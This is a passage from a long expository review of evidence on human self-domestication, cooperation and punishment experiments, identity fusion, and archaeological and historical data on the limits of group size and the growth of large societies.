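Domesticated species also vary in which of these traits they have. *The taming of the neural crest* reports that dogs have all of them but that most domesticated mammals have only some. Lord and colleagues think the evidence is too weak to treat the traits as a general result of domestication. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to them, objects that their criteria were so strict that they excluded traits found in nearly all domesticated animals.

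*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* accepts that the syndrome exists but attributes it to changes in how domesticated animals reproduce. Farmers feed and protect their animals and choose which ones mate, so males no longer have to fight for females and females have less choice of partner. These conditions could change many traits in similar ways across species. If this explanation also applies to humans, more lightly built faces are evidence of a change in how people competed for mates, which could have happened for several reasons.

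Supporters have moderated their claims. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* (2025) acknowledges that not all domesticated animals have every trait and that researchers dispute the biological cause. It still argues that humans share many of them, including childlike faces, a long childhood and more play. The resemblance justifies investigating the hypothesis, but it is less clear-cut than early accounts of the foxes suggested.

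### Are bonobos tamer than chimpanzees?

Hare and Wrangham also think bonobos domesticated themselves. The ancestors of bonobos and chimpanzees separated on either side of the Congo River about one to two million years ago. Bonobos have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains than chimpanzees. They may have had more food because no gorillas competed with them. The extra food would have let females spend more time together and join forces against aggressive males.

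The comparison depends on bonobos being less aggressive than chimpanzees, which recent observations call into question. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,243 aggressive acts among 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos in 22 zoo groups. It found no overall difference between the species, even in physical attacks alone. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive. Bonobo females directed more aggression at males than chimpanzee females did.

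Field studies disagree on whether male bonobos are less aggressive than male chimpanzees. Male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were about three times as aggressive as male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. In another comparison, male chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda physically attacked one another more often than male bonobos at Wamba did. The results may therefore depend as much on the groups studied as on the species.

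These findings weaken the case that bonobos domesticated themselves without ruling it out. Zoo apes don't meet rival groups, and counts of aggressive acts treat a shove and a severe beating as equal. Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of their own group, but nobody has reported this in bonobos. Bryon and colleagues also didn't separate reactive from planned aggression. But if bonobo males are as quick to fight as chimpanzee males, their shorter faces are further evidence that face shape is a poor guide to temperament.

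### BAZ1B and neural crest cells

Some biologists trace the domestication syndrome to neural crest cells. These cells migrate through the early embryo and form pigment cells, parts of the face and the part of the adrenal glands that releases adrenaline. If tame animals have fewer of these cells, or the cells move more slowly, either change could produce a weaker stress response, white patches and a shorter face.

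Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019), in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region*, tested part of this idea in human cells. They studied Williams-Beuren syndrome, in which people lack one copy of 28 neighbouring genes. People with the syndrome tend to be unusually friendly and have distinctive faces. People with an extra copy of the same genes often have autism and contrasting facial features.

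The researchers grew neural crest cells from people with each condition and from others with the usual number of copies of the 28 genes. They then reduced the activity of one of these genes, BAZ1B, by about 40 or 70 per cent. The activity of 448 other genes changed with it. More of these 448 genes than chance would predict have control regions that changed in nearly all modern humans after their lineage separated from Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group.

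Zanella and colleagues called their findings the first empirical validation of human self-domestication. The findings are good evidence that BAZ1B affects how faces develop and may have helped to make modern faces different. The evidence linking it to temperament is much weaker, because cells in a dish have no behaviour to measure. The effect on cell movement was also mixed, since reducing BAZ1B slowed cells with the extra gene copies but sped up cells from people with Williams-Beuren syndrome. There are also so few good Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes that it is hard to tell which genetic differences separated whole populations.

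Later work suggests that other genes in the same region affect friendliness. In the review *WBSCR Locus*, Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues (2025) connect BAZ1B mainly with facial features and name GTF2I and GTF2IRD1 as the leading candidates for the sociability of people with Williams-Beuren syndrome. Variants in both genes, and in a third nearby, are associated with how much attention dogs pay to people. If separate genes affect the face and sociability, evolution could have changed one without the other, as seems to have happened in the foxes.

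### What a calmer temper would change

If the execution hypothesis is right, people became easier to govern and coalitions became better at governing them. A coalition that can safely kill the strongest man in the group can kill anyone else too. It can therefore enforce rules about food sharing, marriage or religion, and people who conform are safer. Wrangham writes that the men who controlled bullies this way became "a power over the group".

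Such executions are a form of policing. Honeybee policing leaves nearly all the breeding to the queen, but killing a man with many wives makes it easier for other men to have families. Executions could have helped keep men's family sizes fairly even, which is one of the limits on conflict that Szathmáry describes. Groups would have had less violent competition, but their members would still have had their own children to favour.

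The process also does not need selection among groups. Wrangham compares good behaviour to a tax that people impose on themselves to avoid punishment. Natural selection can favour such behaviour because it protects the individual. Cultural group selection might have helped customs of execution spread, but people could have become steadily more docile without their groups becoming units of selection.

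A calm temper can also serve a small coalition at everyone else's expense. Obedient subjects benefit rulers who take most of the harvest at least as much as they benefit fair-minded elders. Rival factions can use their ability to plan violence to attack each other, and whole societies can use it in war. Wrangham notes that human societies with more war also tend to have more violence between individuals, so people do not have to be peaceful within their own society to fight together against another.

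If self-domestication began 300,000 years ago, it might help explain how strangers can share a crowded city without constant fights. But people would have been growing calmer for nearly all of that time while still living in small societies, so temperament alone cannot explain why societies became so much larger after farming began.

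## Experiments and surveys on commitment to groups

A honeybee worker dies when she stings a mammal that threatens the hive. If humans are partway through a transition like the honeybee's, some of their motives should also serve the group at their own expense. A calm temper is not such a motive, because it keeps people from fighting their neighbours but does not make them give anything up for their group. Wilson, Van Vugt and O'Gorman, in *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions*, think psychologists have found motives that do. They see moral emotions, punishment and loyalty as human counterparts of the mechanisms that control conflict inside bodies and beehives. They also say the human transition "is not complete", since people still succeed at the expense of others in their group. But many of the findings have simpler explanations. For example, people may expect something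 in return or want to avoid a fine.

### Loyalty to arbitrary groups

People favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. In experiments published in 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues asked schoolboys in Bristol to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They told each boy that his taste had decided his group, but assigned him at random. Each boy then divided points, worth small sums of money, between two others whom he knew only by number and group. He could not give himself any. In one set of options, the choices ranged from 7 points for a boy in his own group and 1 for a boy in the other group, to 19 for his own and 25 for the other. Many boys accepted fewer points for their own group so that it would stay ahead. Wilson and colleagues note that people favour their own group even when they know that a coin toss decided the groups.

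The boys were handing out the researchers' money, so they gave up no money of their own by favouring their group. In 2014, Daniel Balliet and colleagues combined the results of experiments in which people could help others at their own expense. People favoured their own group by 0.42 standard deviations when the players' earnings depended on one another's choices, but by only 0.19 when the recipient could do nothing in return. The preference was also stronger when both people knew they shared a group. Much of this preference therefore seems to come from people expecting better treatment from their own group. Consistent with this, Charles Efferson and colleagues found that players favoured people with the same arbitrary symbol once symbols predicted how others would behave.

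### Public goods and punishment

In a public-goods game, players can keep their money or put it into a fund that benefits everyone. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 112 students played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. Each token in the fund paid all four players 0.4 tokens, so contributing one token produced 1.6 tokens for the group but cost the giver 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each player would end the round with 32 tokens instead of 20. But if one player contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything, that player would end with 44 and the others with 24.

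The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also see each other's contributions and pay to punish one another. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. All the students were anonymous. Some stayed in the same group, while others joined a new random group every round.

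| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round of the fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of players gave everything when others could punish them, while 53 per cent of the same people gave nothing when punishment was not possible. Players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the rest of a fixed group received 6.8 punishment points on average, which would cut a free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to about 14.

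Most of the extra cooperation in Fehr and Gächter's experiments probably came from people avoiding fines, not from self-sacrifice. Contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped in the first round after they removed it. The punishers' behavior is better evidence of a motive that serves the group. In groups whose members changed between rounds, they paid to punish people they were very unlikely to meet again, so any benefit went mainly to whoever was grouped with those people later. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger, which was stronger the less a free rider had contributed.

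Researchers disagree about why contributions start fairly high and then fall when players can't punish each other. One explanation is that many people cooperate if others do, and stop when others give less than they expected. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) argue that many people also want to give a little less than everyone else. If each player gave nine-tenths of the previous round's average, contributions of 10 tokens in the first round would fall below 4 by the tenth.

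*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022) defends the rival explanation that people are mostly self-interested and take time to learn that giving loses them money. In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that people who seemed to match others' generosity did much the same when they knew they were playing with computers, which cannot benefit from kindness. Some of the apparent generosity in these games therefore comes from confusion.

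Cooperation can also decline outside the laboratory, where people have more at stake. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. If a group did not repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit. Sabin and colleagues trace much of the long-term decline to departures from rational behaviour that varied over time, which neither of the two explanations above predicts.

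Criticism alone may not prevent such a decline. In the 40-round games of *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024), ratings that told players only what others thought of them sustained cooperation less well than fines did.

### When players punish the generous

In some places, people also pay to punish those who give the most. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public-goods games with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. Some groups punished high contributors as much as low ones. The journalist Begley reports in *Human Nature the World Over* that average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 per cent of players' money when punishment was available. According to the forum post *Anti-social Punishment*, punishment made little difference to contributions in Athens,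 Istanbul, Minsk, Muscat, Riyadh, Samara and Dnipropetrovsk.

Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of cooperators in countries with weak civic norms and a weak rule of law. This is only a correlation, and *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) points out that punishing cooperators may cause low cooperation rather than result from it. The 2024 experiment varied how many people cooperated, and high levels of cooperation led to more punishment of cooperators.

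The effect of punishment also depends on the task. In experiments in Southern Europe, Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, found that punishing cooperators undermined cooperation in the standard public goods game. But punishment worked well in a version where the smallest contribution determined what everyone received, so the group gained nothing from one member's generosity unless the others matched it.

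*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) found that willingness to punish was widespread among 1,762 adults in 15 populations. But punishment does not always benefit the group. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) used a game in which contributions reduced the group's total earnings. Players still contributed more when others could punish them, which made the whole group poorer. Paying people to punish can also destabilize cooperation. In an experiment with 668 people, *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) tested whether a bonus for punishing makes a fine less convincing as a sign of disapproval. This matters for large societies, which depend on paid enforcers.

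### Identity fusion

Some people feel so united with a group that they say they would die for it, a feeling psychologists call identity fusion. In a common test, people look at pictures of a small circle labelled "me" and a larger one for the group, and choose the picture whose overlap best matches how they feel. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* reports that over 70 per cent of the campaigners in its survey were fused with their campaign group, compared with 41 per cent of participants in the original study by William Swann and colleagues. Fused people keep their sense of self, but they take threats to the group personally and feel that they act for themselves when they act for it.

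Shared suffering seems to be one cause of commitment to a group. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* (2017) presents a mathematical model in which costly help for a group can evolve if people help only those who have been through the same experiences. It also reports surveys of military veterans, members of college fraternities and sororities, football fans, martial artists and twins that linked shared pain to identity fusion, and fusion to willingness to fight and die for the group. *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* (2015) suggests that the bond forms as people think about what they went through. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (2025) concludes that this effect of shared pain wears off, although fusion theory describes the bond as long-lasting.

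In the best-known research on fighters, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 members of Libyan battalions that had fought in the 2011 revolution. Nearly all were fused with both their family and their battalion. When asked which bond was stronger, 45 per cent of frontline fighters chose the battalion, compared with 28 per cent of those who had provided support. *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* (2025) cites this result in explaining that fused people come to regard one another as family. These men had really risked their lives, but they were surveyed after they had fought, so combat may have caused the fusion.

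Most research on fusion measures only what people say they would sacrifice. In 2010, Swann and colleagues asked Spaniards to imagine that a runaway trolley was about to kill five other Spaniards. About three-quarters of fused people said they would jump in front of it to save them, compared with about a quarter of non-fused people.

People are often less generous when the cost is real. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) let participants give up money to spare someone else electric shocks, and participants kept far more of it when the money and shocks were real than when they were imaginary. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that contestants on the game show *Golden Balls* cooperated less when more money was at stake.

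People sometimes die for a group. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) describes "devoted actors", who are most willing to make extreme sacrifices when they are fused with comrades and share values they consider sacred. But armies conscript people and punish deserters, so a soldier's death in battle is not in itself evidence of such devotion.

### Loyalty to comrades and loyalty to the state

A state at war benefits when its soldiers are ready to die for one another, but it can lose control of units whose members care more about each other than about the country. In Libya, fighters' loyalty to one another helped to bring down Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, but it also made it harder to establish a new government. Many battalions kept their weapons and would not submit to that government. In 2014, forces led by fighters from Misrata fought fighters from Zintan for control of Tripoli's main airport, although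 both had opposed Gaddafi.

Campbell had made a similar argument about firms in 1994. In his view, the interests of individuals and of face-to-face groups can both undermine the larger organization. A close-knit department may harm the firm by hiding its own mistakes or protecting a lazy colleague.

*Fusing concept to theory* (2025) explains that fused people may also harm members of their own group whom they see as a threat to it. This is a form of policing, but a frightened or mistaken group may attack people who have done it no harm. A person can also fuse with somebody else's group, and *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others' political struggles* (2018) connects this with extreme support for foreign causes. Strong commitment therefore does not always go to the society that raised a person.

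### Haidt's hive switch

In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes humans as 90 per cent chimpanzee and 10 per cent bee. He proposes that people mostly look after their own interests, but that under the right conditions a "hive switch" makes them group-minded and lets them lose themselves in something larger. Marching, dancing together or feeling awe in nature might trigger it. Haidt thinks competition between groups favoured this ability.

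An early experiment seemed to support the proposal. In 2009, Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath found that people who had walked in step, or sung and moved in time with others, then cooperated more in economic games.

In 2022, S. Atwood, Adena Schachner and Samuel Mehr reported that most studies of synchrony had not properly prevented the experimenters' expectations from affecting the results, and that several independent repeats with better controls had failed to find the original effects. They also asked people who had not taken part in any synchronized movement to predict its effects. Their predictions matched the published results, including the cases in which synchrony had no effect. Participants in the earlier studies may therefore have cooperated because they thought moving together was supposed to make them cooperate.

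Researchers have also studied real rituals, where feelings are stronger. Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues (2013) gave people 200 rupees each at a Hindu festival in Mauritius and let them donate some anonymously to the temple. Men who had just pierced their skin and dragged heavy carts gave about 132 rupees on average, compared with 81 after a collective prayer. People who had only accompanied the men with piercings gave about 161, so people did not have to feel the pain themselves to give more. But the researchers could not assign people to the rituals at random, so those who attended the painful one may already have been more devout.

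If people have a hive switch, it would explain how someone can feel intense unity at a rally and cheat on their taxes the next day. But Ainsworth and colleagues found that groups do not work better at everything when their members lose their sense of individuality.

### Kesebir's comparison with beehives

The most systematic comparison between human psychology and insect colonies is Kesebir's *The Superorganism Account of Human Sociality* (2011), which identifies five features that make a colony resemble a single organism and looks for each in people.

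| Feature of a colony | Human counterpart, according to Kesebir |
|---|---|
| Communication that integrates the members | Language, symbols such as flags, facial expressions, dancing and military drill |
| Unity of action | Joint goals, identification with a group, deference to legitimate leaders |
| Little inherited variation among members | A common culture, which people learn from one another and enforce |
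| A common fate | Fairness, food sharing, monogamy and war |
| Ways of settling conflicts in the group's favour | Guilt, shame, anger at cheats, gossip and exclusion |

People identify with groups strongly enough to affect their hormone levels and political behavior. Kesebir (2019), in *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, cites research in which male sports fans' testosterone rose when their team won and fell when it lost. In another study, Black students in the American South were more likely to join the civil rights movement if they were angry about the treatment of Black Americans in general, while discontent with their own lives mattered less.

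The third feature depends heavily on whom people regard as their own group. In one experiment on conformity, psychology students went along with other psychology students 58 per cent of the time, but with ancient history students only 8 per cent of the time. Culture can therefore make unrelated members of a group alike, but only while they care about belonging to it.

Common fate is the feature that humans match least well. Kesebir acknowledges that group members have largely separate reproductive interests, and looks for other things that make their fortunes more equal. For example, people will spend their own money to even out others' incomes, and those who fear being envied may share what they have, but sharing does not give people the same reproductive interests.

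People show these features most clearly when something threatens their group, especially in war, and less in times of peace and plenty. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 per cent in early September 2001 to 90 per cent at the end of the month, after the attacks of 11 September. Two years later it was back at about 50 per cent. Worker bees, by contrast, don't leave to found families of their own even when nothing threatens the hive.

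Kesebir concludes that people can display all five features "partly and flexibly". The flexibility limits the comparison, because people can change groups and belong to several at once, while a worker bee normally spends her life in one colony. A nurse who belongs to a trade union may feel united with her hospital's managers during an epidemic and oppose them during a strike. *What Is a Society* notes that people have affiliations both within and between societies. Its account of human societies as identity groups also helps to explain how strangers can belong together, because they recognize one another by customs, dress and other markers. But an immigrant can learn new markers, and the immigrant's children may feel that they belong mainly to the new country.

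Kesebir ends the 2019 talk with a definition from a 1794 law book, which describes a corporation as many people united into one body with "the capacity of acting, in several respects, as an individual". A corporation can own property and outlive its founders, but its employees can still resign and join a competitor.

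## Archaeology and historical databases on the limits of group size

People who feel united still have to agree on what to do, and agreement gets harder as a group grows. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 150 people form 11,175 pairs, and one newcomer adds 150 more. If the 150 choose six leaders to speak for them, the leaders form only 15 pairs. Archaeologists use the term scalar stress for the increasing strain that communication and disputes put on a group without hierarchy as it grows.

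### Johnson's groups of six

In *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress* (1982), the archaeologist Johnson started from experiments in which small groups solved problems together. Up to about six members, larger groups made better decisions. Above six, members of groups without a leader agreed less and were less satisfied with the group's performance. Johnson suggested that people can keep track of only so much information at once.

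Disputes among the !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, fit this idea. Camps of 40 to 60 people had three or four serious disputes a year, while a camp of 100 to 150 had about one every two weeks. The larger camp had 2.5 times as many people but about 7.6 times as many disputes. It had 6.3 times as many pairs of people and 7.4 times as many pairs of extended families. Johnson concluded that the extended family was the unit that mattered in large camps. Three camps are too few to establish which unit matters, but disputes clearly increased much faster than population.

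The !Kung could live in camps of more than six people partly because they did not all have to negotiate with one another. Johnson proposed that they agreed first within each small family, then within each extended family and finally among the extended families. This "sequential hierarchy" needs no permanent chief. Among 12 peoples in highland New Guinea, clans had between 39 and 650 members, but the largest political units averaged only about four clans and never had more than eight. Johnson inferred the process from such numbers and admitted not knowing how it worked in practice.

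Similar numbers appear in organizations with bosses. In 52 organizations around Birmingham, England, with between 251 and 16,500 employees, chief executives had an average of six direct subordinates. The range was 2 to 14, so six is common but not a strict limit.

Population is also a poor predictor of how a small society governs itself. Across 24 societies of very different sizes, population and the number of types of political official had a correlation of 0.9, but among the ten societies with 50 to 500 people, the correlation was almost zero.

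### Is there a limit near 150?

The psychologist Robin Dunbar proposed in the early 1990s that people can maintain stable relationships with about 150 others. He compared group size in other primates with the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, and extended the trend to humans. In support of this number, *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists estimates of personal network size from Christmas card lists, phone calls, wedding guests and Facebook friends. The averages run from 78 to 250, with a mean of about 154.

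*'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind, 2021) repeated the primate calculation with newer data. One statistical method gave average human group sizes between 69 and 109, with 95 per cent confidence intervals running from 4 to 520 people. Another gave 16 to 42, with intervals running from 2 to 336. The primate data therefore fit almost any village size. The comparison also depends on researchers' choices. In *Whatever you want*, brain size was significantly related to the number of males in a group only when the analysis included certain other traits.

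These objections leave open whether people's networks average about 150. But a limit on how many people someone can know doesn't limit the size of a society, since people can live under the same laws without ever meeting.

Alberti (2014), in *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, looked for a limit in the splitting of colonies of Hutterites, a Christian farming people in North America. Alberti treated a split as a sign of critical stress and estimated its probability in a community of *n* people as

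*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(18.636 − 0.147*n*))

The formula gives a probability of 50 per cent at 127 people and 99 per cent at 158. Alberti then applied it to other settlements. Jiangzhai, a Neolithic village in China, had about 105 people in its early phase, 255 in its middle phase and 71 in its late phase. The probabilities for these phases are 4 per cent, nearly 100 per cent and nearly zero. The villagers built large communal halls only in the middle phase.

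The threshold of 127 is less informative than its narrow confidence interval of 122 to 132 suggests. Alberti compared colonies that were about to split, most of which had 130 to 210 people, with colonies that had just split, most of which had 60 to 110, so any threshold would have fallen between the two groups. The data do not include colonies that lived peacefully with 140 people for years, so the formula does not give the chance that a colony of 140 will split. Of 20 villages known to have had communal buildings, four had only 75 to 100 people. Alberti suggests that the population estimates for these four were too low, but some small villages may simply have wanted a communal building.

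No single number probably fits every society, because the best size for a group depends on how much effort communication takes. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* models this by subtracting an amount for each pair of members from what the group produces. If each person produces 15 units and coordinating each pair uses up 0.1 units, the group's net output is highest at about 150 people. If coordinating each pair uses up half as much, the best size doubles to about 300.

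### How societies grew past the limit

Hierarchy reduces the number of people who have to negotiate with one another. If each local leader speaks for 25 people and every higher leader supervises six lower ones, one level of supervision covers 150 people, two cover 900 and six cover almost 1.2 million. Johnson thinks this multiplication helps explain why early states expanded so fast. By about 3100 BC, a single king ruled all of Egypt, which then had roughly 900,000 people.

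But messages can become distorted as they pass through a hierarchy. If each of six levels passes on 90 per cent of a report correctly, only 53 per cent reaches the top intact. Writing reduces this loss, because a distant official can read the original. In the Mesopotamian city of Uruk, administrators were recording grain, animals and workers on clay tablets by about 3200 BC. Johnson asked whether people had developed writing partly to solve this problem, but thought the answer was unclear.

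Markers of membership can extend a society beyond a single village. Between about 13,000 and 10,000 BC, the Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean lived in villages of no more than about 200 people. But villages across the region exchanged goods and had similar houses and burials, forming a network of a few thousand people. Shared customs probably helped people trust those from other villages, though customs can also spread through trade between groups that feel no common identity.

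Ritual gives people a set way to behave together, so they have less to negotiate. Around Lake Titicaca in Bolivia, villages of roughly 160 to 280 people split between about 1000 and 800 BC. The archaeologist Matthew Bandy found that the splitting stopped once people created communal structures and ceremonies. People may also have had less free land to move to by then. Johnson warns that a burst of ceremony can be a sign that a group is struggling to get along.

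Money lets strangers trade without having to trust each other to return a favour, and it lets rulers collect taxes from far away. Darius I, who ruled the Persian Empire from 522 to 486 BC, set most provinces' tribute as a weight of silver, according to the Greek historian Herodotus. Silver is much easier than grain to carry across an empire, and rulers can use it to pay soldiers anywhere.

Officials turn these tools into regular administration. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happened in Japan's Kansai region. By about AD 500, its rulers were moving towards registering commoners and controlling them directly. A century later they had a national treasury, a Chinese-style tax system and Chinese script. The leading clan greatly expanded its territory over those two centuries, presumably with help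 from the new administration.

None of these tools was essential by itself. In the early 1500s the Incas ruled perhaps ten million people without coins or a conventional script. They kept accounts on knotted cords called quipus and collected taxes as labour.

### One main dimension of social complexity

The Seshat Global History Databank was designed for questions such as how often these changes went together, which single cases cannot answer. Its researchers use archaeological and historical evidence to code past polities (politically independent societies) century by century.

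In 2018, Peter Turchin and colleagues used the Seshat historical database to compare polities in 30 regions. They reduced 51 variables to nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, government, writing and money. A single combination of these characteristics accounted for 77 per cent of the variation among polities. Someone who knows a polity's population can therefore make a good guess about its government and records. *The two types of society* largely replicated earlier findings with a different statistical method, but it used the same 51 variables, so it would have reproduced any errors in how they were coded.

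Shin and colleagues examined how polities moved along this dimension. At first, population and territory grew faster than writing, money and texts. After what they call the Scale Threshold, these means of processing information grew faster. After the Information Threshold, population and territory again grew faster. Upper Egypt was near the Scale Threshold in about 3600 BC, as was Iceland in about AD 1000. Kansai crossed the Information Threshold between AD 400 and 500.

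The researchers infer that a polity can grow only to a certain size without better records and means of exchange. They also suggest that some unexplained collapses happened because polities outgrew their ability to handle information, but the Seshat database was too small to test this.

The evidence is weaker for the thresholds than for the main dimension. The second dimension, which separates size from information processing, accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation, and Shin and colleagues identified the thresholds mainly by looking at graphs. A sequence in averages also does not prove that a lack of writing held back any particular polity.

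The Americas fit the sequence badly. Of the six American regions sampled, only Cuzco under the Incas crossed the thresholds. Cahokia, a large town near modern St Louis, came close to the Scale Threshold in about AD 1200. Shin and colleagues think most of these societies stayed too small to need writing, perhaps because they had no animals that could carry riders or heavy loads. But the sample leaves out the Maya, who had a full writing system, and the Aztecs and Teotihuacan, which were among the largest societies in the Americas.

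### War and farming as drivers

In *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, Currie, Campenni and colleagues (2021) argue that war can enlarge a polity in two ways. Conquerors need new institutions to govern the people they have defeated, and groups with institutions that keep them large and coordinated tend to win, which is a form of cultural group selection.

Turchin and colleagues simulated the rise of large states on a map of Africa, Europe and Asia. Groups fought their neighbours, and war became more intense as horse-based military technology spread from the Eurasian steppe. The simulated states appeared in much the same places as real ones between 1500 BC and AD 1500. This match shows that war could have produced the pattern, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Currie and colleagues report that later statistical work supported the steppe warfare explanation and found that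 regions with a longer history of farming had large societies for longer.

In 2022, Turchin and colleagues tested rival explanations for social complexity by checking how well more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible drivers predicted later changes in it. The best-supported combination was productive agriculture and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. This is better evidence than a simple correlation because the researchers took account of which change came first, but a third factor could still have encouraged both cavalry and large states. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* argues that no single cause can explain such a complicated trait, and lists population, information, shared beliefs and environmental risk among the possible causes.

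The result partly fits Gowdy and Krall's view that farming was important, but it also helps explain the long gap between the first farms and the first states. Military competition gave people a reason to build a large state or submit to one.

### Disputes about the coding

All these results depend on how researchers turn patchy evidence into numbers, as Seshat's researchers learned after publishing a 2019 letter in *Nature* about whether belief in moralizing gods came before or after large societies. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the analysis had treated missing evidence about such gods as evidence that people did not believe in them. The authors retracted the letter in 2021.

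A related problem affects the findings about writing. Societies that wrote left better evidence of their officials, courts and treasuries, so researchers may score them as more complex partly because they know more about these societies.

*Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on long-term history, describes other criticisms. Seshat's polities tend to be larger and more politically complex than those in comparable databases. Steven Wernke, who studies the Andes, has questioned how the database's categories represent sovereignty in the Inca domain. In 2026, critics from archaeology, economics and research on the origins of states disputed conclusions the Seshat group drew from its data. The review also raises the question of whether the patterns describe human societies in general or mainly the farming and herding civilizations of the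 Old World.

### Carmel's series on the largest societies

*Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) uses archaeological and historical records to examine whether whole societies are becoming individuals. It tracks size, specialization and inseparability, which all increased when single cells became bodies and solitary insects became colonies. For each date, it considers only the largest known polity of the time.

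| Approximate date | Largest polity or network | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13,000 BC | Forager tribe | Hundreds | 2 to 4 |
| 13,000 to 10,000 BC | Natufian network | A few thousand | 2 to 4 |
| 3800 to 3100 BC | Uruk and its surroundings | Up to 90,000 | More than 10 |
| 2500 BC | Egypt | 1.6 million | More than 60 by about 1900 BC |
| 500 BC | Persian Empire | 17 to 35 million | Hundreds by Roman times |
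| AD 1500 | China | Over 100 million | No estimate |
| AD 1982 | China | Over 1 billion | Thousands in modern lists |

The largest polity grew by a factor of about ten million. The sharpest change began with Mesopotamian city-states such as Uruk, which Egypt soon overtook in size. Maximum size rose from thousands to millions in about 1,300 years and took another 4,400 to reach billions. Uruk also had the first elaborate division of labour, including potters, weavers, metalworkers, clerks and soldiers.

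Carmel's series tracks record sizes and deliberately leaves out declines, so it can only go up. Even if societies grew and shrank at random, some would still break the record from time to time. Currie and colleagues provide a better test because they look at how many polities of each size existed. Small, simple societies became rarer over time and the most common size increased, which suggests that something favoured larger societies, although many individual polities shrank.

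Much of the later growth also reflects the increase in the world's population. At its height, the Roman Empire probably had about a quarter of the world's people, while China had a little over a fifth in 1982. By this measure, the largest polity has not become more dominant in the last 2,000 years.

Inseparability is the weakest of the three measures. It means that people cannot leave, survive and have children in complete isolation from other societies. Carmel has no data on how often ancient groups managed this, and infers that it became nearly impossible once cities had specialized workers, so inseparability is not evidence independent of specialization. Polynesians founded an isolated society on Rapa Nui (Easter Island) as late as the 1100s or 1200s, but they were farmers and sailors who could take most of the skills they needed with them.

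Carmel also finds that humans specialized in a different order from cells and insects. Early bodies and insect colonies first divided into members that reproduced and members that did not, when they had hundreds of members. Other specializations came much later, in groups of millions. Human societies developed potters and clerks when they had only thousands of members, and they still have no reproductive specialization, even with more than a billion members.

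Carmel replies that a cultural transition does not need a reproductive division of labour, because societies can become more complex when people change their behaviour. That may be true, but this division does the most to align the interests of cells or worker ants. Without it, the comparison rests on size, specialization and dependence, and a trading network can have all of these without being an individual.

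### Four predictions

Carmel presents the transition as a hypothesis and makes four predictions about what should happen as societies become more complex:

- Societies should regulate and control their members more, which researchers could measure by counting new regulations each year.
- They should meet more of people's basic needs, such as food, health and safety. The number of government ministries is one rough measure.
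- Conflicts between an individual and society should end in society's favour more often. Court cases between the state and individuals could show this.
- Population should depend less on climate, because people's fate would depend more on how their society fares.

Three of these predictions would probably come true even if no transition were happening. A richer state can afford more regulators and hospitals, and trade protects people from a bad harvest whether or not their society is becoming an individual. The prediction about conflicts is more useful, because someone who thinks modern states protect individual rights would expect the opposite. Researchers would need to interpret court records carefully, since prosecutors tend to bring cases they expect to win and many disputes never reach a judge.

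In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow challenge the assumption that larger societies need more control from above. They describe early cities that seem to have had no kings or powerful central administration. Between about 4100 and 3300 BC, people in what is now Ukraine built settlements with more than a thousand houses but no known palace. Mohenjo-daro, in modern Pakistan, had brick houses, drains and a great public bath by about 2500 BC, and archaeologists have not found clear signs of a ruler there.

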